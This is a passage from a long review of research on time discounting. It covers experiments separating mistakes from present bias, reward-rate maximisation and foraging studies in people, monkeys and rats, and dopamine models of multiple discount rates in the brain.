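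Economists often estimate β from the shape of such a curve. Enke and colleagues did this with the mirrors and got a δ of 0.96, which was correct, and a β of 0.85. In an ordinary experiment that β would count as strong evidence of present bias, but here nothing was delayed, so the true β was 1.

People's answers to the two kinds of question were also correlated, at 0.34 across matching questions after allowing for the differences between questions. Enke and colleagues say this is similar to the correlation between the answers people give, several months apart, to identical questions about delays.

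### Uncertain people and harder questions

Two further experiments measured signs of error in choices about real delays. One asked 645 people about hypothetical money. The other asked 500 people about UberEats food vouchers worth $40 to $50, and each person had a 25 per cent chance that one of their choices would count. After each set of choices, participants in both experiments said how certain they were that their answer reflected what the later payment was worth to them. They also answered two sets of questions twice.

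In the money experiment, people expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions and gave different answers to 60 per cent of the repeated questions. Their implied yearly impatience fell by a factor of 4.5 between delays of about one month and seven years when they had doubts, and by a factor of 2 when they had none. In decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, impatience declined only 10 per cent as strongly as in the other decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that mistakes account for at least 90 per cent of the decline, although this conclusion assumes that confident, consistent people have the same preferences as everyone else.

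Another 302 people faced questions that were deliberately hard to read. For some, $40 appeared as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", and for others the dates appeared in a similar form. They had 25 seconds to answer. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7 to 35.2 per cent, and their choices became more hyperbolic. A fixed preference or a fixed hazard would not lead us to expect that writing $40 as an arithmetic problem changes how people discount it.

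These experiments also count against risk as the main explanation. Participants in the hypothetical experiments were told to assume that payment was certain. In the voucher experiment, every voucher appeared in the person's account within ten hours, even if they couldn't use it for months. The hyperbolic pattern appeared in both kinds of experiment.

Mistakes also explain subadditivity, the extra discounting that appears when a long delay is split in two. No fixed set of weights can produce this effect. Enke and colleagues found it only in people who doubted their answers, and it was just as strong in the mirrors as with real delays.

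### What remains of present bias

Tests of stationarity, which add the same delay to both options, are less vulnerable to such mistakes than estimates of β from the shape of a curve. People may misjudge what a six-month gap between the options is worth, but the gap stays the same when the delay is added, so the error should largely cancel out.

When Enke and colleagues added four to six months to both payments, implied yearly impatience fell by about 4 percentage points in the main experiment and by 3 to 4 points in the other two. People's doubts about their answers didn't predict the size of this effect. Adding shrinking steps to both options in the mirrors had the opposite effect, making people seem 4 points less patient. So people do seem to have some genuine present bias over money, but much less than the shape of the curve suggests.

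Augenblick and colleagues' experiment on effort has a similar safeguard, because the students made the same choices twice. Enke and colleagues suspect that complexity also affects choices about consumption, but they haven't tested this.

### Blurred views of the future

Other theories place the error in how people imagine the future. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Xavier Gabaix and Laibson describe people who are completely patient but can only estimate what a future reward will be worth to them. The estimates are right on average but become noisier with delay, so a sensible person gives more weight to a prior guess when the reward is further away.

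If the prior guess is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the best estimate of a reward is the noisy estimate divided by (1 + k × delay). The constant k is the noise variance added by each unit of delay, divided by the variance of rewards in general. With k = 0.1 per month, a reward worth 60 in ten months seems worth 30 on average. Sozou derived the same hyperbola, but this derivation assumes no hazard or impatience.

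Such people reverse their choices as rewards approach, as present-biased people do, but they don't want to commit in advance, because they expect to see the options more clearly later.

Samuel Gershman and Rahul Bhui add that people can reduce the noise by thinking harder, which is more worthwhile when the stakes are high. People should then discount large rewards less than small ones, which is the absolute magnitude effect. Enke and colleagues cite their experiments as evidence that noise may cause this effect too. However, theories about imagining future rewards or perceiving time can't directly explain mistakes about money that arrives immediately. Enke and colleagues think the difficulty is more general and comes from combining several pieces of information into one value.

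### Objections to the mirror method

Ryan Oprea had earlier used mirrors to study risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25, almost the same as their riskless mirrors, such as 10 per cent of $25 for certain. Oprea concluded that mistakes explain much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk.

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, a 2025 reply, attributes Oprea's results to a confusing design. One of its authors, Uri Simonsohn, reports on the blog Data Colada that 75 per cent of Oprea's participants made errors on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly but not the lotteries. Of all participants, 21 per cent valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of the same amount, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

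Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the pattern remains among people who made no errors when measured by the mean instead of the median. But a few careless answers can shift a mean considerably. Simonsohn points out that random answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale, so people who answer at random overvalue small amounts and undervalue large ones.

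The same problem could affect the mirrors for delay. Enke and colleagues' lists ran from $2 up to the full payment, so a careless person would often choose something near half the payment at any delay. Such choices would produce a hyperbolic curve, like the one in the table above, and a correlation between the two tasks. The curve would still reflect a mistake, but the size of that mistake might depend on the list format. Experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates often find a β close to 1 for money, and Enke and colleagues accept that the method may matter.

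*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested both mirrors and confidence ratings with more than 4,000 people, again using choices about risk. Many participants mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones. The similarity between choices in the two kinds of task largely disappeared among people who understood the tasks, or when a red box reminded participants that there was no risk. Low confidence was also a poor sign of error. When people were asked to explain their doubts about risky choices, half of the main reasons they gave were that the chosen option might turn out badly, and only 22 per cent suggested that they thought they could have chosen better.

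Bernheim and colleagues didn't test choices about delay, and some of Enke and colleagues' results are hard to explain by confusion between the tasks. Adding months to both options made people seem more patient, but adding shrinking steps to both made them seem less patient. If people had treated the steps as months of waiting, both changes should have had the same effect. Enke and colleagues also checked that participants understood the confidence question to be about their own valuation, not about whether they would be paid. Even so, nobody has repeated the delay experiment with Bernheim and colleagues' safeguards, so the figures of 86 and 90 per cent are probably less secure than the finding that mistakes can create a hyperbolic curve.

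### Could people still be aiming to discount exponentially?

If the β–δ model describes what people want, they discount exponentially between future dates but give extra weight to today. Someone who regards that extra weight as a temptation could treat δ as their real discount factor and β as an obstacle to acting on it. But we can't tell from their choices alone whether they see it that way or endorse the extra weight.

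If unknown risk causes the hyperbolic pattern, the pattern reflects people's beliefs about the world. They might care equally about rewards at every date and still discount hyperbolically because they expect that some rewards will never arrive. Better information about the risk would change their choices without changing their aims.

The mirror experiment shows that hyperbolic choices don't rule out an exponential aim. Participants had money at stake and their best strategy was to discount by 4 per cent per step, but their answers were still hyperbolic. This doesn't show that people discount exponentially when delays are real. A completely patient person who made the same halfway error as in the table would value every delayed payment at 75 per cent of its amount. Their choices would fit a β of 0.75 and a δ of 1, even though they had no present bias.

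Seeing whether people stand by their choices can help distinguish a preference from a mistake. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This suggests that many of them didn't have a firm preference for money now, though some may have just deferred to the expert.

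## Do people maximise reward per unit of time?

In most of the experiments described so far, people could earn other rewards while they waited for one. Other delays prevent this, since someone standing in one queue can't stand in another, and a bird digging for one grub can't catch a second. If choices like these recur, an agent that maximises average reward has a reason to prefer sooner rewards, even though it gives equal weight to rewards at every date.

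### What a pursuit is worth

In *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025) use "pursuit" to mean anything that takes time and may bring a reward. They measure a pursuit's value by the immediate reward that would give the agent the same average reward per unit of time.

Let r_in be the reward from the pursuit and t_in the time it takes. Between one chance to start the pursuit and the next, the agent spends a time t_out on other things, which earn ρ_out per unit of time. If it accepts the pursuit every time, its average reward is

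g = (r_in + ρ_out × t_out)/(t_in + t_out)

Now replace the pursuit with an immediate reward v that takes no time. The average becomes (v + ρ_out × t_out)/t_out. Setting the two averages equal and solving for v gives

v = (r_in − ρ_out × t_in)/(1 + t_in/t_out)

For example, suppose the pursuit brings a reward of 20 and takes 10 seconds, with 10 seconds between pursuits. If the agent earns nothing in between, it gets 20 every 20 seconds, or 1 per second. An immediate reward of 10 every 10 seconds would give the same average, so the pursuit is worth 10. If the agent also earns 5 between pursuits, its average is 25/20 = 1.25 per second and the pursuit is worth (20 − 5)/2 = 7.5.

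The value also equals r_in − g × t_in, where g × t_in is the charge for time in the average-reward optimality equation. In the second case, the charge is 1.25 × 10 = 12.5. Sutlief and colleagues divide this into an opportunity cost and an apportionment cost. The agent could have earned 0.5 per second by refusing the pursuit, so the opportunity cost of 10 seconds is 5. The remaining 7.5 is the apportionment cost, which arises because a longer pursuit also delays the next one. When the agent earns nothing between pursuits, the opportunity cost is zero and the whole charge of 10 is apportionment cost.

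### Why a rate maximiser looks hyperbolic

If the pursuit still brings 20 but takes a different length of time, its value changes as follows:

| Time the pursuit takes | Value if the agent earns nothing in between | Value if it earns 5 in between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 | 20 |
| 5 seconds | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 seconds | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 40 seconds | 4 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 2.9 | −1.4 |

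The middle column follows the simple hyperbolic formula exactly, with k = 1/t_out = 0.1 per second. If the gap between pursuits were 40 seconds, k would be 0.025 per second and the agent would seem four times as patient with the same objective. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, trace this link to behavioural ecologists, who used it to explain hyperbolic discounting without assuming that animals have an inborn dislike of delay.

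In the right-hand column, the value reaches zero at 40 seconds, when the pursuit earns 0.5 per second, the same as the agent's other activities. The agent should refuse any pursuit that brings 20 but takes longer than 40 seconds. A hyperbola never reaches zero, so it fits this column badly. The estimate of k would be 0.17 from the value at 10 seconds but 0.25 from the value at 20 seconds.

The formula also produces two of the anomalies found in surveys. If the agent earns 5 in between, a reward of 20 after 10 seconds is worth 37.5 per cent of its size, and a reward of 40 is worth (40 − 5)/2 = 17.5, or 44 per cent. The agent seems to discount large rewards less, which is the absolute magnitude effect. A loss of 20 after 10 seconds is worth (−20 − 5)/2 = −12.5, or 62.5 per cent of its size, so the agent also seems to discount losses less than gains. Both effects disappear if the agent earns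 nothing in between.

Adding the same delay to both options can also change the agent's choice. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between a reward of 10 after 5 seconds and a reward of 15 after 15 seconds, with 5 seconds between trials and no other rewards. Always taking the 10 brings 10/10 = 1 per second and always taking the 15 brings 15/20 = 0.75, so it should take the 10. If every trial begins with an extra 20-second wait, the averages become 10/30 = 0.33 and 15/40 = 0.375, so it should take the 15.

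Sutlief and colleagues conclude that such a reversal is not a sign of irrationality. But it is different from breaking a plan. When the 20 seconds are over, the agent still values each second at 0.375, so waiting 10 more seconds gives up 3.75 and brings an extra 5. It takes the 15, as it planned, whereas a hyperbolic discounter might switch to the 10. Rate maximisation can therefore explain why impatience falls with delay, but not why the Berkeley students put off work they had planned to do.

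### Five yen or twenty

In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* (2006), Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues had twenty men choose repeatedly between 5 yen after a short delay and 20 yen after a longer one (about 5 and 20 US cents). The screen showed a white square for the small reward and a yellow square for the large one, each partly covered in black patches. Choosing a square filled in some of its patches every 1.5 seconds, and the reward came when the square was full. The small reward took roughly 1 to 4 seconds and the large one 4 to 14, and the delays changed on every trial. The men had 1,050 seconds in total, so a long wait for one reward left less time to earn others.

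For any delay S to the small reward, there is some longer delay L to the large reward at which a person has no preference. Plotting L against S gives a line whose slope depends on how the person values delay:

| Rule | No preference when | Line | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | 20γ^L = 5γ^S | L = S + log 4/log(1/γ) | 1 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 20/(1 + kL) = 5/(1 + kS) | L = 4S + 3/k | 4 |
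| Constant charge g for time | 20 − gL = 5 − gS | L = S + 15/g | 1 |

The average slope was 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.51 between people. When Schweighofer and colleagues fitted a more flexible formula to each man's choices, 14 had a slope of almost exactly 1, four had slopes between 1.4 and 2.4, and two had slopes above 3. They concluded that most of the men discounted exponentially.

But the result fits average-reward maximisation equally well, because subtracting a fixed amount of value for each second also gives a slope of 1. Schweighofer and colleagues' calculations support this reading. Without assuming any discounting formula, they calculated which straight line would earn the most money in the task, and its slope was exactly 1.

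Maximising the average makes a reward's value fall hyperbolically with delay if the same delay repeats, and linearly if it doesn't. In Sutlief and colleagues' formula, the pursuit takes the same time at every encounter, so lengthening it lowers the average itself. In the yen task, the delays change from trial to trial. One long delay hardly affects the average over hundreds of seconds, so each extra second reduces the reward's value by the same amount.

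Exponential discounting is also an unlikely motive because the men received all their earnings at the end of the experiment. A reward of 20 yen earned after 14 seconds reached them no later than 5 yen earned after 2. By waiting, they lost only the chance to earn more. (Seeing each reward displayed might have been pleasant in itself, and their choices did affect how soon that happened.) Schweighofer and colleagues mention an experiment by Forzano and Logue in which people were more impulsive when they got juice after each choice than when they got money or points to exchange at the end.

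Changing the amounts on a few trials could distinguish the two explanations. If a rare trial offered 10 or 40 yen, an exponential discounter would accept the same extra delay for the larger reward as before, because the ratio between the rewards is still 4. A rate maximiser would accept twice the extra delay, because the difference between the rewards has doubled while the average reward per second has barely changed.

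### The average of rates and the rate of averages

A hyperbolic chooser in the yen task can wait too long for a large reward because it compares rates within a single trial. Suppose trials are 1.5 seconds apart and it can have 5 yen after 3 seconds or 20 yen after 13.5. Counting the gap, the small reward brings 5/4.5 = 1.1 yen per second and the large one 20/15 = 1.3, so it chooses the large one. But the extra 15 yen take 10.5 more seconds to earn, which is 1.4 yen per second. The men earned an average of 1,840 yen in 1,050 seconds, or about 1.75 per second, so they would have done better to take the 5 yen and move on to the next trial.

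Choosing the best rate on each trial maximises the average of the trials' rates, which is different from the long-run rate. Suppose one trial brings 10 units of reward in 1 minute and another brings 10 units in 9 minutes. The rates are 10 and 1.1 per minute, and their average is 5.6. The agent has earned 20 units in 10 minutes, so its long-run rate is 2 per minute. The average of the rates is higher because it gives the short trial as much weight as the long one.

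The distinction matters when delays vary. A third kind of trip that always brings 10 in 3 minutes has a rate of 3.3 per minute, better than the 2 per minute from an equal mixture of short and long trips. An agent that averaged rates would choose the mixture, because its rates average 5.6. Classical foraging models divide expected gain by expected time, so in these models the spread of delays doesn't affect an animal's choice if the mean stays the same (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1995). *Rate currencies and the foraging starling* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1996) calls confusing the two calculations the "fallacy of the averages". It compares several possible measures of rate using starlings' choices between cues that signalled different delays to food.

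### When to leave a tree

In foraging experiments, participants decide how long to stay with a source of reward that is running out. The ecologist Eric Charnov showed in 1976 that the best rule is to leave when the next reward would bring less per unit of time than the average for the whole environment. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem.

For example, suppose the first pick from a tree yields 10 apples, each later pick yields one fewer, and every pick takes 3 seconds. If the next tree is 6 seconds away, the best plan is to make five picks and leave. This gives 40 apples in 21 seconds, or 1.9 per second. At that rate, three seconds yield 5.7 apples, so the fifth pick, which yields 6, is worth making and the sixth, which yields 5, is not. If the next tree is 24 seconds away, the best average falls to 1.09 per second, and the best plan is to make seven picks.

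People don't need to know the average reward in advance. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* points out that people in foraging tasks are never told how much reward they give up by spending time, so they have to learn it from experience. Zalabak et al. (2026) add that if all the trees are similar, one threshold based on the average reward is enough for every tree.

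Constantino and Daw studied how people learn this cost in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (2015). Participants harvested apples from a tree whose yield declined, and could move to a fresh tree at any time. According to the review *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience*, people's leaving times depended on how rich the environment was, as the marginal value theorem predicts. The review also describes experiments in which people gathered berries. They stayed longer in a patch when the next one was further away, and their leaving times were close to optimal.

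These patterns alone don't rule out discounting, because an exponential discounter would also leave a tree sooner in a rich environment, where the next tree would be worth more. Constantino and Daw's comparison of two learning algorithms is more informative. One algorithm learned the average reward and used it to decide when to leave, and the other was a temporal-difference method. The average-reward algorithm fitted people's choices better. This is evidence that people track something like g, though the comparison covered only two of the many algorithms people might use.

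*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports that in most studies, people, monkeys and rodents stay at a source of reward for too long to maximise their reward per unit of time. One proposed explanation is that they dislike turning down an immediately available reward. Discounting could also make them stay too long, because the rewards from leaving come only after the journey to the next source.

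### The same choice in two formats

In *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, Carter, Pedersen and McCullough (2015) tested whether people come closer to the best long-run rate of reward when a choice resembles foraging. They adapted a study of blue jays for students at the University of Miami, with 216 in one experiment and 163 in another.

In the standard format, students chose between 25 cents after a short delay and 50 cents after a longer one. In the foraging format, everyone waited through the short delay and received 25 cents. They then chose between waiting for another 25 cents and starting a new trial. The amounts and total times were the same in both formats. In one condition, for example, the 25 cents came after 5 seconds and the full 50 cents after 60 seconds. Which option was better depended on the time between trials:

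| Time between trials | Long-run rate (cents per minute) | Rate until the next reward, standard format | Rate until the next reward, foraging format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 42.9 for 25 cents, 33.3 for 50 cents | 300 for 25 cents, 50 for 50 cents | 42.9 for leaving, 27.3 for staying |
| 90 seconds | 15.8 for 25 cents, 20 for 50 cents | 300 for 25 cents, 50 for 50 cents | 15.8 for leaving, 27.3 for staying |

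The table shows why the format might matter. Someone who considers only the time until the next reward always takes the 25 cents in the standard format, even when the 50 cents gives a better long-run rate. In the foraging format, the same rule gives the best long-run choice, because anyone who leaves must wait out the time between trials before getting the next reward. Some biologists therefore suggest that animals evolved to use this rule, which works in the wild and fails only in the standard laboratory task.

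The students' choices depended on the long-run rate. In the standard format, each extra cent per minute in favour of the larger reward raised the odds of choosing it by 6 per cent. In the foraging format, each extra cent per minute raised the odds by a further 4 per cent in the first experiment and 5 per cent in the second. An advantage of 10 cents per minute would therefore multiply the odds by about 1.8 in the standard format and by 2.7 or more in the foraging format.

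But the students were also biased toward the larger reward. In the standard format, when both options gave the same long-run rate, the odds of choosing the 50 cents were about 2.2 to 1. When the 25 cents gave the better rate, they showed no reliable preference for the 25 cents in either format. Their main error was being too patient, whereas researchers usually find that animals are too impatient. Carter and colleagues cite a review of three experiments in which rats chose the larger reward only 20 per cent of the time and pigeons 3 per cent, although it gave them three times as much food.

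Part of the students' patience may have been sensible. The researchers told them the session would last 90 minutes, but it ended after a fixed number of trials. A student who realised this would earn the most by taking 50 cents every time, however long it took. Carter and colleagues accept that this could explain the overall bias towards patience, though not why choices varied with the long-run rate.

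Two programming errors also affected the first experiment. In the standard format, some students who should have had 90 seconds between trials had only 30, and in the foraging format, some students went to the wrong reward first. In the second experiment, students stayed at one computer instead of walking between stations, and their choices again followed the long-run rate more closely in the foraging format.

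Carter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives clearer evidence that people count time after a reward. People chose between 4 points immediately and 10 points after 15 seconds, with each point worth a cent. In one group, the next trial followed at once, and only one person ever chose the 10 points, on only a third of trials. In the other group, a 15-second wait followed the 4 points, and everyone chose the 10 points on the vast majority of trials. Both groups faced the same delays before each reward, so a discounting formula could explain the difference only if one group happened to be much more patient.

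### Monkeys and the wait after a reward

Animals seem to give much less weight to waits that come after a reward. In a standard task for monkeys, the smaller reward comes sooner but is followed by a longer pause, so every trial takes the same total time. Always taking the larger reward would therefore give the most juice, but monkeys often take the smaller one.

Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) tested whether monkeys neglect the pause after a reward. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes the standard version of their experiment, in which the delay before the reward and the pause after it added up to 6 seconds, with an average pause of 3 seconds. It also describes a version in which the pause was the same whichever reward the monkey chose, and the experimenters varied it from 0 to 10 seconds. They fitted a model in which monkeys maximise reward per unit of time but may misjudge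 the pause. In the standard version, and at every pause longer than 0 seconds in the other, the monkeys behaved as if the pause were shorter than it was.

An apparently strong dislike of waiting could be a mistake about the time between trials. Suppose a monkey can have 100 units of juice after 1 second, followed by a pause of 5 seconds, or 150 units after 4 seconds, followed by a pause of 2 seconds. The true rates are 100/6 = 16.7 and 150/6 = 25 units per second. If the monkey treats each pause as lasting 1 second, the rates seem to be 100/2 = 50 and 150/5 = 30, so it takes the smaller reward. In general, an animal that treats the pause as lasting w seconds ranks rewards of size r and delay D by r/(D + w), which gives the same ranking as hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/w.

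Monkeys don't ignore the pause completely, though. Namboodiri and colleagues point out that an animal that considered only the delay before a reward would have an infinite k, but every study has found a finite k. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* suggests that animals track time less precisely when they have little control over what happens, as during the pause. A model based on this idea reproduces the underestimates.

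If the standard intertemporal choice task measures an animal's patience, it should predict how the same animal forages. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task than in a Standard Intertemporal Choice Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys both kinds of task in each session. In the standard task, the monkeys' fitted discount parameter k ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a delay of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds halved a reward's value.

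In the foraging task, a monkey could stay in a patch and get juice after 0.6 seconds, slightly less each time. It could also leave, which took 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds and brought no juice but restored the original amount. The monkeys stayed longer when leaving took longer, and their choices were close to the best ones. After the researchers removed outliers, three monkeys tended to stay a little too long and the fourth showed no significant bias. All four left much earlier than their k in the standard task predicted, so they were more willing to give up an immediate reward for better ones later. From day to day, a monkey's impatience in one task didn't predict its impatience in the other.

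This experiment used only four animals, too few to show much about how monkeys differ from one another. But it is strong evidence that a discount rate estimated from one task may not carry over to another, even when both involve juice and delays of a few seconds.

### The malapportionment hypothesis

Sutlief and colleagues try to explain why animals and people often choose impatiently between two rewards but do well when they only have to accept or refuse one. Their malapportionment hypothesis is that people and animals judge the reward rates inside and outside a pursuit correctly but give too little weight to the time outside it.

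In the earlier example, the agent spends 10 seconds between pursuits and earns 5 in that time. Suppose it can now choose between a reward of 8 after 5 seconds and a reward of 15 after 12 seconds. Always taking the smaller reward earns (8 + 5)/15 = 0.87 per second, and always taking the larger earns more, (15 + 5)/22 = 0.91. An agent that counts only half the time between pursuits, and half the reward earned then, calculates 10.5/10 = 1.05 for the smaller and 17.5/17 = 1.03 for the larger, so it takes the smaller reward.

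The same agent chooses correctly when it accepts or refuses a single offer. It should accept any pursuit that earns more per second than its other activities, and it calculates their rate as 0.5 per second whether it counts a reward of 5 in 10 seconds or 2.5 in 5. If it misjudged only the time, counting the full reward of 5 but only 5 of the 10 seconds, it would think it earned 1 per second elsewhere and would wrongly refuse a pursuit that brought 8 in 10 seconds.

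This idea is more general than neglect of the pause after a reward, because it covers everything that happens outside the current pursuit. It also makes testable predictions. Compared with an ideal rate maximiser, people should discount more steeply but show smaller differences between large and small rewards and between gains and losses.

However, the 2025 paper is entirely theoretical. Sutlief and colleagues chose the hypothesis because it fits a pattern in earlier studies, but some evidence doesn't fit that pattern. For example, the Miami students chose the larger reward too often. Foraging experiments are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Underweighting time outside a good pursuit makes the average reward seem too high, so an agent that used this average as its threshold would leave trees too early, whereas most people and animals leave too late. The hypothesis is about starting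 pursuits, so an additional bias against leaving could explain the difference, but then a single error would no longer explain all the results.

### From lived delays to choices over years

These experiments show that people can act as if they discount future rewards because waiting uses time in which they could earn other rewards. They don't show that the same reason explains a preference for $500 today over $550 in a year. Someone who chooses the $550 can earn, eat and sleep as usual in the meantime, so waiting doesn't keep them from other rewards.

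Sutlief and colleagues consider a case in which the agent keeps earning ρ_out while it waits, so the value of the reward becomes r_in/(1 + t_in/t_out). Discounting is less steep than before but still hyperbolic, because the next offer comes only after the wait. The fraction of value lost no longer depends on the size or sign of the reward, so their explanation of the magnitude effect and of the difference between gains and losses doesn't apply. If new offers also arrive during the wait, waiting doesn't lower the reward rate, and a rate maximiser is indifferent between getting the money now and later.

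The theory also fails if the wait counts as occupied time. Carter and colleagues note that a person who maximised reward per unit of time in a common money questionnaire would always take the sooner payment, since it takes almost no time. But people sometimes choose to wait. The theory therefore predicts either too much patience or too little, depending on whether it counts the wait.

Lukinova and colleagues found that how steeply people discount also changes with the time scale. A decay rate of about a quarter per second fitted the men in the yen task. At that rate, a reward several minutes away would be worth practically nothing, so the men must have adopted it for the task.

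For the same reason, comparisons between people and animals can mislead. Animals usually have to wait out each delay with nothing else to do, while people usually answer questions about delays that don't interrupt their lives. Sutlief and colleagues suggest that this is why people often seem more patient, and note that people discount much more steeply when they have to wait for real rewards. People and animals may both produce hyperbolic curves, but *Time discounting and time preference in animals* (2016) argues that this similarity, the usual basis for comparing species, may be coincidental.

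Some long-term choices resemble the experiments. A person who takes two years off work to get a degree gives up two years' wages, so the opportunity cost of time is large and easy to estimate. But few people make such a choice often enough to learn an average reward by trial and error, as people can when they pick apples for half an hour. Working lives also end, so people may care more about total earnings over their remaining years than about a long-run average.

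## Does the brain use a single discount rate?

People discount at very different rates over seconds and over months. Their brains might adjust a single rate to suit each task, or use several rates at once. Researchers have looked for these rates in the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from rewards.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, set out the standard theory that brief changes in dopamine activity represent the error that a temporal-difference learner uses to correct its estimates:

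δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

The theory explains three observations. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to an unexpected reward. Once an animal has learned that a tone predicts the reward, the neurons respond to the tone and much less to the reward. If the reward then does not arrive, their activity drops.

The discount factor γ determines how strongly the neurons should respond to the tone. Suppose an unexpected tone comes four seconds before a reward of 1. If γ is 0.8 per second, the tone raises the expected discounted reward from about 0 to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so the error is 0.41. If γ is 0.5, the error is 0.06. Researchers can therefore estimate γ by comparing responses to tones that predict the same reward after different delays.

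The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task in which monkeys completed several steps, with reward more likely toward the end. Their dopamine responses closely matched the errors in predicting a discounted sum of future rewards. Researchers long assumed that dopamine neurons broadcast a single error to the whole brain, which would imply a single γ.

### Many exponential learners

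Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, proposed that the brain contains many learners, each of which discounts exponentially at its own rate. In their simulations, each learner has a γ drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses by combining the learners' values with equal weight. The average of γ^D over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + D), so the agent discounts a delay of D steps hyperbolically. (Averaging over unknown hazard rates gives a hyperbola for the same reason.)

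The agent as a whole is time-inconsistent even though each learner is time-consistent. Suppose it has two learners, with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.3 per day, and must choose between 10 on one day and 15 the next. If the 10 is available today, the learners value the 15 at 13.5 and 4.5, an average of 9, so the agent takes the 10. Ten days before the 10 is due, the averages are 1.74 for the 10 and 2.35 for the 15, so the agent plans to wait. The learner with γ = 0.3 always values the 10 more, but it gives distant payments almost no value, so its effect on the average is small at first and grows as the payments approach.

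The learners must also keep separate value estimates. If they share one set, each learner discounts the average value of the next state instead of its own estimate. With γ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the value then halves at every step, so a reward ten steps away keeps only 1/1,024 of its value. With separate estimates it keeps 1/11, which matches the hyperbola. A single learner that applied the hyperbolic formula afresh at each step would also halve the value every time.

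Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that a few dozen learners closely approximate a hyperbola. A larger share of impatient learners makes the agent discount more steeply, which could explain why smokers, problem gamblers and people who abuse drugs discount more steeply than others. But the model is hard to refute, because other mixtures of learners produce curves that aren't hyperbolic. It does predict a hyperbola when the learners are evenly spread and have equal votes, but most of the men's choices in the task with rewards of 5 and 20 yen didn't fit one.

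### A test with three payments

A series of payments can also test whether the brain averages many exponential learners. Each of these learners values the series by adding up the discounted values of the separate rewards, so their average is also a sum of separate values. A rival model uses a single learner that discounts hyperbolically by tracking how far a reward's value has already fallen. In that model, rewards close together in time raise one another's value.

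For example, suppose someone will receive three $1,000 payments, after 6, 18 and 30 months, and k is 0.08 per month. Discounting each payment separately gives a present value of $676 + $410 + $294 = $1,380. With the same k, the rival model gives roughly $1,600.

In *Discounting of reward sequences* (2014), Zarr, Alexander and Brown tested both predictions with 25 people, nearly all students at Indiana University. The participants made hypothetical choices between an amount of money now and a delayed option. In half the conditions, the delayed option was three payments of $1,000, either one year or five years apart. In the others, it was a single payment of $1,000 or $3,000. The first or only payment came after 3 to 84 months. Over 14 choices, the researchers adjusted the immediate amount until it was about as attractive as the delayed option.

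Zarr and colleagues used the sum of separate hyperbolic values to represent the many-learners model. This sum fitted significantly better than the rival model, but not significantly better than a single exponential discounter. The exponential model also fitted best for 7 of the 25 people, more than any of the other six models tested. The data were noisy, with an average error of $272 across the models.

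The experiment therefore supports the idea that people discount each reward separately and add up the results, but not necessarily the idea of many learners. Someone with one hyperbolic discount curve and no internal learners would make the same choices. The three payments were also equal, so the test couldn't detect the preference for sequences that improve over time, which Loewenstein and Prelec found in choices about meals.

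### Time horizons in the rat striatum

Brain recordings can test more directly whether the brain uses several discount rates. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum, a region that receives many dopamine signals and helps guide choices. They used a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine is present and recorded the light through optical fibres.

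In the clearest test of discounting, five rats learned that different tones predicted a sugar pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. At every recording site, tones that predicted an earlier pellet produced a larger response. In the ventral striatum, at the bottom of the striatum, the response to the 0.6-second tone was only slightly smaller than the response to an unexpected pellet. In the dorsolateral striatum, at the upper outer edge, it was much smaller. The estimated discounting was therefore steepest in the dorsolateral striatum, least steep in the ventral striatum and intermediate in the dorsomedial striatum, which lies between them.

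The same order appeared in how far back each part tracked past rewards. Twelve rats poked their noses into holes to get pellets, and the chance of getting one changed without warning. Dopamine responses to a pellet were smaller when recent rewards had been frequent, as we would expect if the rats were less surprised. Responses in the dorsolateral striatum depended on the most recent rewards, while those in the ventral striatum depended on a longer history.

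These differences may suit each part's job. The dorsolateral striatum helps control brief movements, which need quick feedback, while the ventral striatum helps keep an animal working toward a delayed reward. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that the brain could apply the same γ per step in both places, but with steps of different lengths. If γ is 0.9 per step, a reward one second away keeps 35 per cent of its value at ten steps a second and 90 per cent at one step a second.

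The recordings don't show whether each part discounts exponentially, because exponential and hyperbolic curves put the parts in the same order and each signal combined dopamine from many neurons. Earlier evidence was inconsistent, with some brain-imaging studies suggesting that the ventral striatum discounts especially fast.

### Differences between single neurons

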